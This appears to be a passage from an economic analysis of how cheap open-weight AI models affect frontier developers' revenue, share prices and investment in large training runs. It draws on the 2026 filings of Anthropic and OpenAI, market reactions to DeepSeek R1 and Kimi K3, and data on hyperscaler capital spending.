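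More recent theory deals with open-weight models directly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that chooses a licence fee and how much to disclose, a company that builds an application on the developer's model, and a rival developer that arrives later. Greater openness makes the application cheaper to build, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The application company learns the quirks of the model it uses, and much of that knowledge is useless with another model. If this learning is strong enough, the developer does best by charging little at first, so that the application company gains experience and stays.

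This theory treats the quality of the developer's model as fixed, so it can't show whether anyone would train a better one. It does explain how a developer can keep earning after a rival catches up (*b* in the formula). But customers who stay out of habit would also stay with the old model, which raises *O*, so a developer with very loyal customers has less need of a new model even though it can easily afford one.

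### How long a frontier lead lasts

The best evidence of how long a lead lasts comes from a few releases. Taboga finds that DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and the full version one month earlier. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability, which put it close to Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5, released in June. Before Kimi K3, the best open-weight model had been GLM-5.2, about five points below the best closed one.

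These releases became famous because they were unusually close to the frontier, so a typical lag is probably longer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. Epoch AI similarly found that models for personal computers reached frontier abilities within a year. A lead on general tests probably lasts between four months and a year over the best open-weight models, and closer to a year over really small models.

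Kimi K3 threatened a frontier developer's lead without being a small capable model, so the two kinds of rival need separate estimates. Running the Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

A commercial lead can outlast a technical one. OpenRouter is a marketplace built for easy switching, yet the share of its traffic going to the four big US developers' closed models had hardly changed a year after the release of R1, a cheap model that matched one of their best. That share then fell to 23% over the following six months. Rivals also need chips to serve the customers they win. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

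PitchBook makes a similar point about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which it credits with 54% of business spending on AI coding. Companies have built the agent into their systems for testing and releasing software, so they can't just swap the model. This protection may be weakening, though, because a company that has already moved some work to a second supplier will find the next move easier.

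### What new models have earned

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on figures reported by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. Sales evidently did not cover OpenAI's research, and investors had to make up the difference.

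OpenAI's growth in the summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much revenue a new frontier model can add. The Financial Times reported in August, as Willison relays, that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter to over $40 billion, and that the launch of GPT-5.6 in July had ended a slow start to the year. If the model was responsible for the whole increase, about $10 billion a year, and stayed ahead for six months, it would have brought in about $5 billion of extra revenue, or $2.5 billion after serving costs at a margin of one half. Some of the growth would surely have come anyway, but OpenAI might also have lost customers if it had released nothing, and avoiding that loss counts as part of the gain.

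Much more is known about Anthropic, which published its S-1 in October 2026 and filed an amended version a week later. An S-1 is the prospectus that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The table uses figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

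| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | −1.67 |
| Second | 11.56 | 0.97 |
| Third | 16.96 | −0.57 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the figure a year earlier. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Since Anthropic paid extra to get computing quickly, it probably had plenty of customers.

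Existing customers weren't leaving in large numbers either. Rijo reports that Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that a group of customers was paying about nine times what the same group had paid a year before, even though they could have moved to cheaper models. The figure is an average over all their spending, so growth in a few huge accounts can hide the loss of many small ones. About 250 customers had each paid Anthropic $10 million or more in the past twelve months.

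Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic blamed price cuts for about $600 million of lost growth, but that explains only a little of the slowdown, since revenue still rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, falling behind another frontier developer hurt Anthropic's growth more than cheap models did, and the remedy is a better model. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation.

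Anthropic's customers and investors see a danger in cheap models. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to them "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Miles Clements of Accel, an Anthropic investor, said the period when customers chose only frontier models "was not a durable era", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026).

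Anthropic lists falling token prices among the risks in its S-1. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers that commit to minimum spending over several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for that quarter.

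Anthropic's own commitments run much longer. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts them at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that total, $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030. Payments of $69.8 billion are due by the end of September 2027. Four quarters of revenue at the level of the third quarter of 2026 would total $67.8 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing just to cover its computing and pay its staff. Williams estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

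These contracts complicate the substitution argument. A developer that must pay for its chips whether or not customers use them saves little by cancelling a training run. If cheap models took many of its customers, it would have idle chips, and training would be one of the few useful things to do with them. It could also rent them out, but probably at a low price if the whole industry had spare capacity. In the short run, losing customers might even free computing power for the next model. Over several years the effect would reverse, because a company with falling sales couldn't sign such contracts again.

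According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so for now it could pay for a large training run out of cash even if its current models earned much less. Its return on such a run is harder to estimate, because reports of the S-1 conflict on how its computing costs divide between training and serving customers. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research and development computing in the first half of the year, which is more than the $8.945 billion for all computing and infrastructure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

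Sales may not be the main reason to train the next model. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to "close the loop", meaning that Anthropic would use its models to help develop their successors, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in the amended filing that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A model that speeds up research is worth having even if few customers will pay for it, and cheap rivals hardly affect that part of its value unless they can do the research too.

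### Two forecasts from 2026

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) expects frontier models to become something like luxury cars. They would still be technically superior and could remain profitable, but only a minority of customers would need them, for work such as new science or long, unsupervised tasks. Open models would do everything else at prices frontier developers couldn't match.

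The forecast starts with a frontier training run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026. Matsuoka assumes that the computation in such a run grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if memory chips stay scarce. By 2030, a run would cost $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴, or about $18 billion. With scarce memory, it would cost about $38 billion. Meanwhile, the cost of reproducing the previous frontier would fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million, because anyone can start from an open model and improve it by reinforcement learning and distillation. The leader would then pay several thousand times as much as the follower, compared with about 40 times in 2026.

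The length of a lead matters much more at those prices. The following table shows the extra margin a developer would have to earn each month to recover the cost of a run before rivals caught up, ignoring later earnings.

| Cost of the run | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (2026) | $0.25 billion a month | $0.13 billion a month |
| $18 billion (2030) | $3 billion a month | $1.5 billion a month |
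| $38 billion (2030, scarce memory) | $6.3 billion a month | $3.2 billion a month |

Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. It could probably afford a $1.5 billion run easily, even with the experiments and failed models that cost more than the final run. An $18 billion run would need a far bigger business or a longer lead over rivals. Claude Fable 5 received roughly a tenth of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic, which was too little to support a run of that size at 2026 prices.

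Whether a niche can pay for such runs depends on what happens to premium prices. Under what Matsuoka calls sticky pricing, companies keep paying high prices for reliability and legal assurances, and to avoid the trouble of switching. Under coupled pricing, software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model lowers premium prices along with the rest. The evidence favoured sticky pricing when Matsuoka wrote in July 2026. Anthropic had been earning about 42% of OpenRouter's revenue from about 11% of its tokens, so its customers paid almost six times as much per token as everyone else's. The price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn were a move towards coupling, though it is unclear how far their own costs had fallen.

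Matsuoka divides the future into five scenarios. Closed developers keep clear pricing power in three of them, which have a combined probability of 50%, while a crash in which a major developer has to find new capital or merge gets 25%. These probabilities are judgements, and the one for a crash changed from 15% to 30% and then to 25% as Matsuoka revised the paper. The forecast also assumes that training runs will keep growing, so it can't be used to predict whether developers will keep paying for them. It describes a market in which small models take most of the traffic and the largest training runs keep growing, probably at fewer companies.

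Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes much further, arguing that training foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build products on) stopped giving a lasting advantage in about 2025. Each generation cost far more than the last, from about $43,000 for GPT-2 to perhaps $500 million for GPT-4.5, but brought a smaller improvement. Open models then matched the leaders for most purposes, and GPT-5 improved on OpenAI's previous best model with less pre-training. Grogan also thinks that cloud companies inflated the cost of training by investing in developers that spent the money on the investors' cloud services, and that this arrangement is collapsing.

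The argument about improvements relies on test scores that cannot exceed 100%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 70% to 86.4%. The gain was only about 16 points, but the newer model made fewer than half as many mistakes. Grogan also compares the reported cost of DeepSeek-R1, under $6 million, with Amodei's 2024 projection that frontier runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The lower figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. More importantly, it is the cost of matching a model that OpenAI had already built, while Amodei was talking about models that nobody had built yet. The low cost of matching an existing model is therefore weak evidence about the cost of building a more advanced one, although it helps explain why leads are short.

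Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since Grogan published the paper in March, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that application companies were displacing foundation model developers. But two good quarters can't show that an advantage will last, and the claim about durability is the stronger part of the case. A developer that must spend several times more on each model to stay a few months ahead is in a weaker position than its revenue suggests.

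### Precedents in software and medicine

Other industries have faced cheap substitutes for expensive products. Taboga's example is open-source software, which many vendors in the 1990s saw as a threat to their survival. Three decades later, free and paid software both thrive, and Taboga gives four reasons. First, the free versions mostly suited organisations with their own engineers, while others wanted a finished product and technical support. Second, vendors bundled their software with services that were harder to copy. Third, free components made new products cheaper to build, and the whole market grew. Free web servers, for example, helped create the commercial internet, whose companies then bought databases and cloud computing. Fourth, some vendors adopted the free software themselves, as Microsoft did when it began to offer Linux on its cloud service.

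All four have parallels in AI, and OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models. But Taboga notes that the comparison is imperfect, because open-weight models come from companies that pay for costly training runs and publish the results for strategic reasons. Those companies could stop, whereas volunteers kept much of open-source software going. Open-source software also hurt firms whose main product became free. Sun Microsystems, which sold computers with its own version of Unix, lost ground to cheaper machines running Linux and became part of Oracle in 2010.

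The precedent shows where profits went, but not who will pay for the next advance. An industry can prosper while its firms stop investing in the product that became a commodity. Investment in large models depends largely on whether the companies that own the cloud services and customer relationships still need a better model to sell those services. Google may, since a weak model would make its other products less attractive. A cloud company that can host several good open models has less reason to train its own.

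*Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose?* (2014), by Lee Branstetter, Chirantan Chatterjee and Matthew Higgins, directly measures how generic drugs affect investment in new ones. It compares the spread of generics in different areas of medicine with the number of new drugs that companies began to develop there. When generic penetration rose by 10%, early-stage research in the same area fell by about 8%. The effect was smaller but still substantial when they used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of generics from other factors.

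A cheap model with last year's abilities can make this year's improvement hard to sell, through a mechanism close to the one in the substitution argument. Generic drugs have a similar effect. A generic competes with any new drug for the same disease as well as with the brand it copies. If a cheap pill already controls most patients' cholesterol, a slightly better one will be hard to sell.

Cheap AI models differ from generic drugs in important ways, though. A patent usually protects a new drug for years after it goes on sale, and its maker knows roughly when generics will arrive. An AI developer has a lead of months and no comparable right to stop others from building an equally good model, so it never had most of the protection that a drug maker loses when generics arrive. A generic is also a true copy of the original, while a cheap model tends to fall short on long or unfamiliar tasks.

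Branstetter and his colleagues found that where generics spread, drug companies shifted their research towards biologics, complex medicines made from living cells, which are much harder to copy than ordinary pills. The equivalent in AI would be long and difficult tasks, where distillation works worst and customers will pay most for reliability. Developers that respond to cheap rivals by concentrating on those tasks will probably need stronger models, so cheap competition could sustain investment in large training runs even though it reduced research on ordinary drugs.

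## What investors concluded from DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Customers' bills show how cheap rivals have affected frontier developers so far. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, and they moved sharply after the releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The US market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most, which suggests that investors drew different conclusions from the two models.

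### How to read a share price

An event-window return is the percentage change in a share's price over the few days around an announcement. The price is roughly what investors will pay now for a company's future profits. If they expect a profit of *D* per share next year, growing at a rate *g* for ever, and want a return of *r* on their money, they will pay

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

With *r* at 10% and *g* at 6%, the share costs 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5.2%, the price falls by 17%, to about 21 times next year's profit. Nvidia's shares also fell by 17% after R1, so sellers may still have expected its profits to grow strongly. A rise in *r* to 10.8% would cut the price just as much without anyone changing their view of the company's profits.

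Share prices also move with the whole market. To isolate the effect of an announcement, researchers estimate how much a share's price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual move. They call the difference the abnormal return.

Neither kind of return measures investment in training. Nvidia sells chips for inference as well as training, and its profit also depends on chip prices. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the largest models, were not publicly traded at the time of either release. Cheap rivals can also lower a developer's expected profit while giving it more reason to train a new model, if they hurt its old model more than the new one.

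### R1 and the demand for chips

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Even GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, cost more than four times as much as R1.

Investors took a week to react. R1 came out on 20 January, but public attention peaked on 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion of its market value. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the returns around the two releases:

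| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

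The returns are measured from the first day's close to the last day's close, so the R1 column covers one trading day and the K3 column covers two.

After R1, companies that supply computing lost the most. Taboga attributes this to investors seeing R1 as news about how much computation AI needs. If a developer could train and run a frontier-class model for a small fraction of the usual cost, forecasts of chip sales were too high. Javier Correonero, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*, said the case for these companies had been "that more spending led to better outcomes". European chip-equipment makers also fell, with ASML down 7% and ASM International down 12%.

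Meta and Amazon buy many chips, so they stood to save money if AI needed less computation, and their shares rose slightly. These savings don't fully explain the share movements, since Alphabet and Microsoft are also big buyers and their shares fell. Alphabet and Microsoft may have had more to lose from a cheap rival, because Alphabet sells its own models and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI.

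Many in the industry drew the opposite conclusion from the investors who sold. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and expected use of AI to soar as it became cheaper. Stacy Rasgon of the brokerage Bernstein called the panic overblown and made a similar argument about demand. Nvidia pointed out that running models like R1 takes a lot of its chips. These arguments were plausible, but Microsoft and Nvidia had an obvious interest in making them. The later elasticity estimate from OpenRouter was too low to make a Jevons paradox likely in the short run.

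Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, but did not close above their 24 January price until June. R1 can't account for the whole delay, because the US tariff announcements in April hit the entire market. Meanwhile, Nvidia's revenue kept growing. Taboga puts it at $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same months a year later. Anyone who sold because they expected chip sales to shrink was wrong. It is harder to say whether R1 raised or lowered those sales.

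### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm came from a report that DeepSeek had trained its model for $5.6 million. The figure comes from the company's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers V3's pre-training, extra training on long texts and a brief post-training stage. It leaves out earlier research, trial runs, staff pay and chip purchases. A later peer-reviewed paper put the computation for R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, so the two together come to less than $6 million.

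Taboga compares these sums with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of computing costs for other training runs: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The comparison is reasonable because all the figures are for the computation in a training run. Comparing $5.6 million with the billions that a US developer spends in a year would be misleading. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion. Amodei's essay that January put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek's saving was also smaller against that more recent US model than against GPT-4.

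DeepSeek itself reported most of its cost figures, and outside analysts doubted them. But the $5.6 million figure for V3 is not implausibly low. It is about a fourteenth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That is a 4.5-fold saving a year, including any savings from cheaper chips, which falls within Epoch AI's plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year for efficiency gains alone.

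DeepSeek had also published the cost figure in December 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares fell. Investors who had ignored it probably began to take it seriously in late January because R1 matched o1 on reasoning tests and millions of people downloaded the app.

### Who gained from R1

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) looked for gains among American companies that might use such models. Zhao counted mentions of generative AI in companies' earnings calls during 2023 and 2024, split the companies at the median number of mentions, and left out those that sell AI models or the hardware for them. Zhao measured abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January, adjusting for the market and for the usual differences in returns between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

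Companies that had talked more about AI did about 1.2% better than the rest, worth roughly $200 billion across 733 firms. The gap was larger among firms short of money and among firms with secrets to protect, which could run an open-weight model on their own machines. The gap did not reverse over the following month. Zhao examined AI providers and their hardware suppliers separately and found an abnormal return of −4.6%.

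The window also included Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January and the announcement the next day of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Zhao repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs or the election and found no similar effect. Stargate would tend to raise the shares of hardware suppliers, so their loss from R1 may have been larger than 4.6%.

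The 1.2% is a difference between two groups, so AI users may not have gained in absolute terms. But it suggests that investors expected cheap models to spread the use of AI, as in the proliferation argument. They also seem to have expected the benefit to go to the users, while the argument holds only if some of the money reaches companies that train large models.

### Kimi K3 as another supplier

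Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3 and $15 per million output tokens, five to seven times as much as DeepSeek had charged for R1. K3 also produced about 130 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. Investors had no reason to conclude from these numbers that frontier AI now needed much less computation.

Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, lost the most after K3. Zhipu had made GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax had the only open model that took images and video directly. Both depended on selling models much like Moonshot's, so a strong new supplier threatened nearly all their business. Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open models, but they have other income from cloud services, shops, games and advertising, and neither lost much more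 than 1%.

There is also some evidence on US developers from contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, which let people bet on the value of Anthropic and OpenAI before their shares were listed. The Anthropic contracts fell by 1.8% and the OpenAI contracts by 5.0%. Taboga warns against comparing these falls with ordinary share returns, because few people trade the contracts.

Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused the returns in the table. Both windows overlapped with an earnings season. In July 2026, chip shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. AI shares had already slumped in June (Associated Press, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). Other news may have hidden part of a release's effect or added to it, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls even as upper limits on that effect.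 The war is a poor explanation for the gap between Zhipu and Alibaba, though, because it gave investors no obvious reason to sell one Chinese AI developer and keep the other.

K3 may have changed who could afford to train the next large model. After its share price fell 35%, Zhipu would have to issue about 54% more shares to raise the same amount of money. Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of around $30 billion, about 100 times its annual recurring revenue. If investors were willing to pay that, they were still eager to fund a company whose best model anyone would be able to download.

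Rivals responded quickly to both releases. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut prices twice within days of the R1 panic and launched a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook K3 within days. Pre-training takes weeks or months, so both companies must have started these models before R1 and K3 came out. Competition may have brought the launches forward, but the launches are weak evidence of whether it changed training budgets.

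### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October 2026 and had fallen more than 10% by 5 November. It lost 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since 2020. Most other companies did better. The S&P 500 fell about 1% in October, but Sohn (2026) calculated in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* that a portfolio with equal sums in all 500 companies would have gained about 5%.

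Investors gave several reasons. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and many voters had backed limits on data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected for 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors also doubted that AI spending would pay off, and higher interest rates were making it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow. Shares in one of them, CoreWeave, fell 12% on 5 November, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record.

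Nvidia had a leadership crisis in mid-November, in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned on 23 November. *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (International Business Times, 2026) also mentions weaker forecasts for spending on AI chips. Nvidia's shares had fallen 23% the week before his return, even though it had reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) thinks investors were judging how companies finance AI rather than AI itself. Yields on ten-year US government bonds were near 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates, which increases *r* in the formula above, so part of the fall may have had nothing to do with expected profits.

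Reuters did not list cheap models among the causes on 5 November, but analysts had been discussing them for weeks. In October the investment bank Jefferies asked whether cheap open Chinese models would force a "reset" of the industry just as cloud companies were trying to earn back trillions of dollars of spending, according to ServerNews' *Jefferies* (2026). A week later, Phillips wrote in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that falling token prices raised doubts about an AI boom built on supposedly unlimited demand for computing. Cheap models could thus have added to the concern about returns even where investors didn't name them.

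The economist Dean Baker went further in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), arguing that the fundamental problem was that "AI is cheap". He claimed that Chinese open-weight models could do the vast majority of tasks, that OpenAI and Anthropic would never earn trillions of dollars from cheap models of their own, and that almost no one has any use for frontier models. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, even though few customers chose its most expensive model. The narrower claim about trillion-dollar revenues is more convincing, because a company can have plenty of customers and still earn too little to justify its share price.

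The rent for AI chips rose during 2026 while token prices dropped, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Rent should have fallen if cheap models had reduced the need for computing, as investors feared after R1. A shortage of chips or data centres could explain the rise, but there was no sign of a glut.

Anthropic's share price is also evidence against cheap models being the main cause of the sell-off. Few companies depend more on customers paying for frontier models, yet on 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the price at which they were first sold to the public in November. Companies often set that price low to make sure the shares sell, so the gain exaggerates investors' confidence. Still, investors who mainly feared cheap models would be unlikely to have bid up Anthropic while selling the companies that build data centres.

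The last big fall of the period, on 4 December, followed a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at roughly $50 billion for two months, about 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini (2026) relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model was partly to blame. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Customers who left for Opus were choosing another expensive model. But OpenAI had also cut its prices earlier as buyers turned to cheaper models, which probably held its revenue down too.

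A loss of investors' confidence, whatever its cause, can reduce training by making money harder to raise. OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it sought. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, but a person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last nearly three years, so OpenAI was in no immediate danger of having to abandon its next large run.

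## What developers and cloud companies spent and built

If the substitution argument is right, developers will spend less on large training runs. If the proliferation argument is right, they will spend more, or more developers will attempt such runs. From 2023 to December 2026, capital spending rose every year, while the training runs behind the best models hardly grew for about two years and then apparently started growing again. The number of developers near the frontier rose slightly.

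### Capital spending and chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do most of the building. Together they spent $155 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), an annual count on Charles Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics. His *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion for 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compares the companies' plans for 2026 as of January and October. The table is in billions of dollars, and its company figures for 2024 are calculated from the growth rates for 2025.

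| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | over 140 | 170 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | over 640 | 720–740 |

These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. About $28 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to assets outside its cloud division, which would include warehouses and satellites. The totals also leave out some AI spending. Meta owns only a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from the other owners.

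These companies' spending plans in the weeks after DeepSeek R1's release suggest that it had not convinced them that AI needed much less computing. Meta kept the 2025 budget of $60–65 billion that it had announced on 24 January 2025, the last trading day before Nvidia's shares fell. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year to June. Alphabet and Amazon announced their 2025 budgets in early February, at about $75 billion and $100 billion. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all later spent more than they had announced.

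A company that has already ordered chips and started building can't easily stop, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of R1's effect on investment. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up construction. The 2026 budgets are better evidence because the companies set them a year after R1. In February, Angelo (2026) put those budgets at more than $630 billion, at least 50% more than the companies spent in 2025, and the budgets rose further during the year.

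Kimi K3 had no visible effect on these plans either. Between July and October 2026, Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars that year unless AI developers deliberately slow down.

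Capital spending grew by 62% in 2024, before R1. At that rate it would have reached about $407 billion in 2025 and $659 billion in 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was 2% above that projection, and plans for 2026 are about 11% above it. One year's growth is a crude baseline, but Epoch AI also found that a steady growth rate of 72% a year fit the filings of these four companies and Oracle from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. If cheap models greatly reduced capital spending by replacing large ones, something else must have raised it by at least as much.

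The boom is large enough to show in the US national accounts. Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was 2.5% of the economy in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024 (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). Business investment in software stayed on its old trend.

Chip sales also grew, with Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubling between early 2025 and early 2026. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but efficiency may not have caused the growth. Nvidia's sales were already rising quickly before R1, and agents and reasoning models also use more tokens per task.

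Greater efficiency doesn't always raise the total use of a resource. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, report that the world's data centres did 550% more computation in 2018 than in 2010 while using only about 6% more electricity. They expect reasoning models to be different, because more computation keeps improving the answers and developers can use any saving for longer reasoning. That may be right for research, but the elasticity of about one estimated on OpenRouter suggests that customers respond less strongly, at least in the short run.

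### How companies use the chips

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If customers' use of agents had grown less than 4.6-fold, serving them would have taken a smaller share of the chips than before, leaving developers more for research and training.

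Nobody publishes a full account of how companies divide their chips between training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest that experiments take far more computing than final training runs. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure was nearly 60% of its revenue for that quarter. This spending covers serving customers as well as research, so it doesn't show how large Anthropic's largest training run was.

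### Why the best models stopped growing

Capital spending soared, but the training runs behind the best models grew little. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the computation used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, but those runs often didn't produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4. Had their computation grown fivefold a year, they would have used about 56 times as much.

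GPT-4.5 was an exception, pre-trained with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training computation. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that estimate predicts. By then, though, researchers had found much cheaper ways to improve models.

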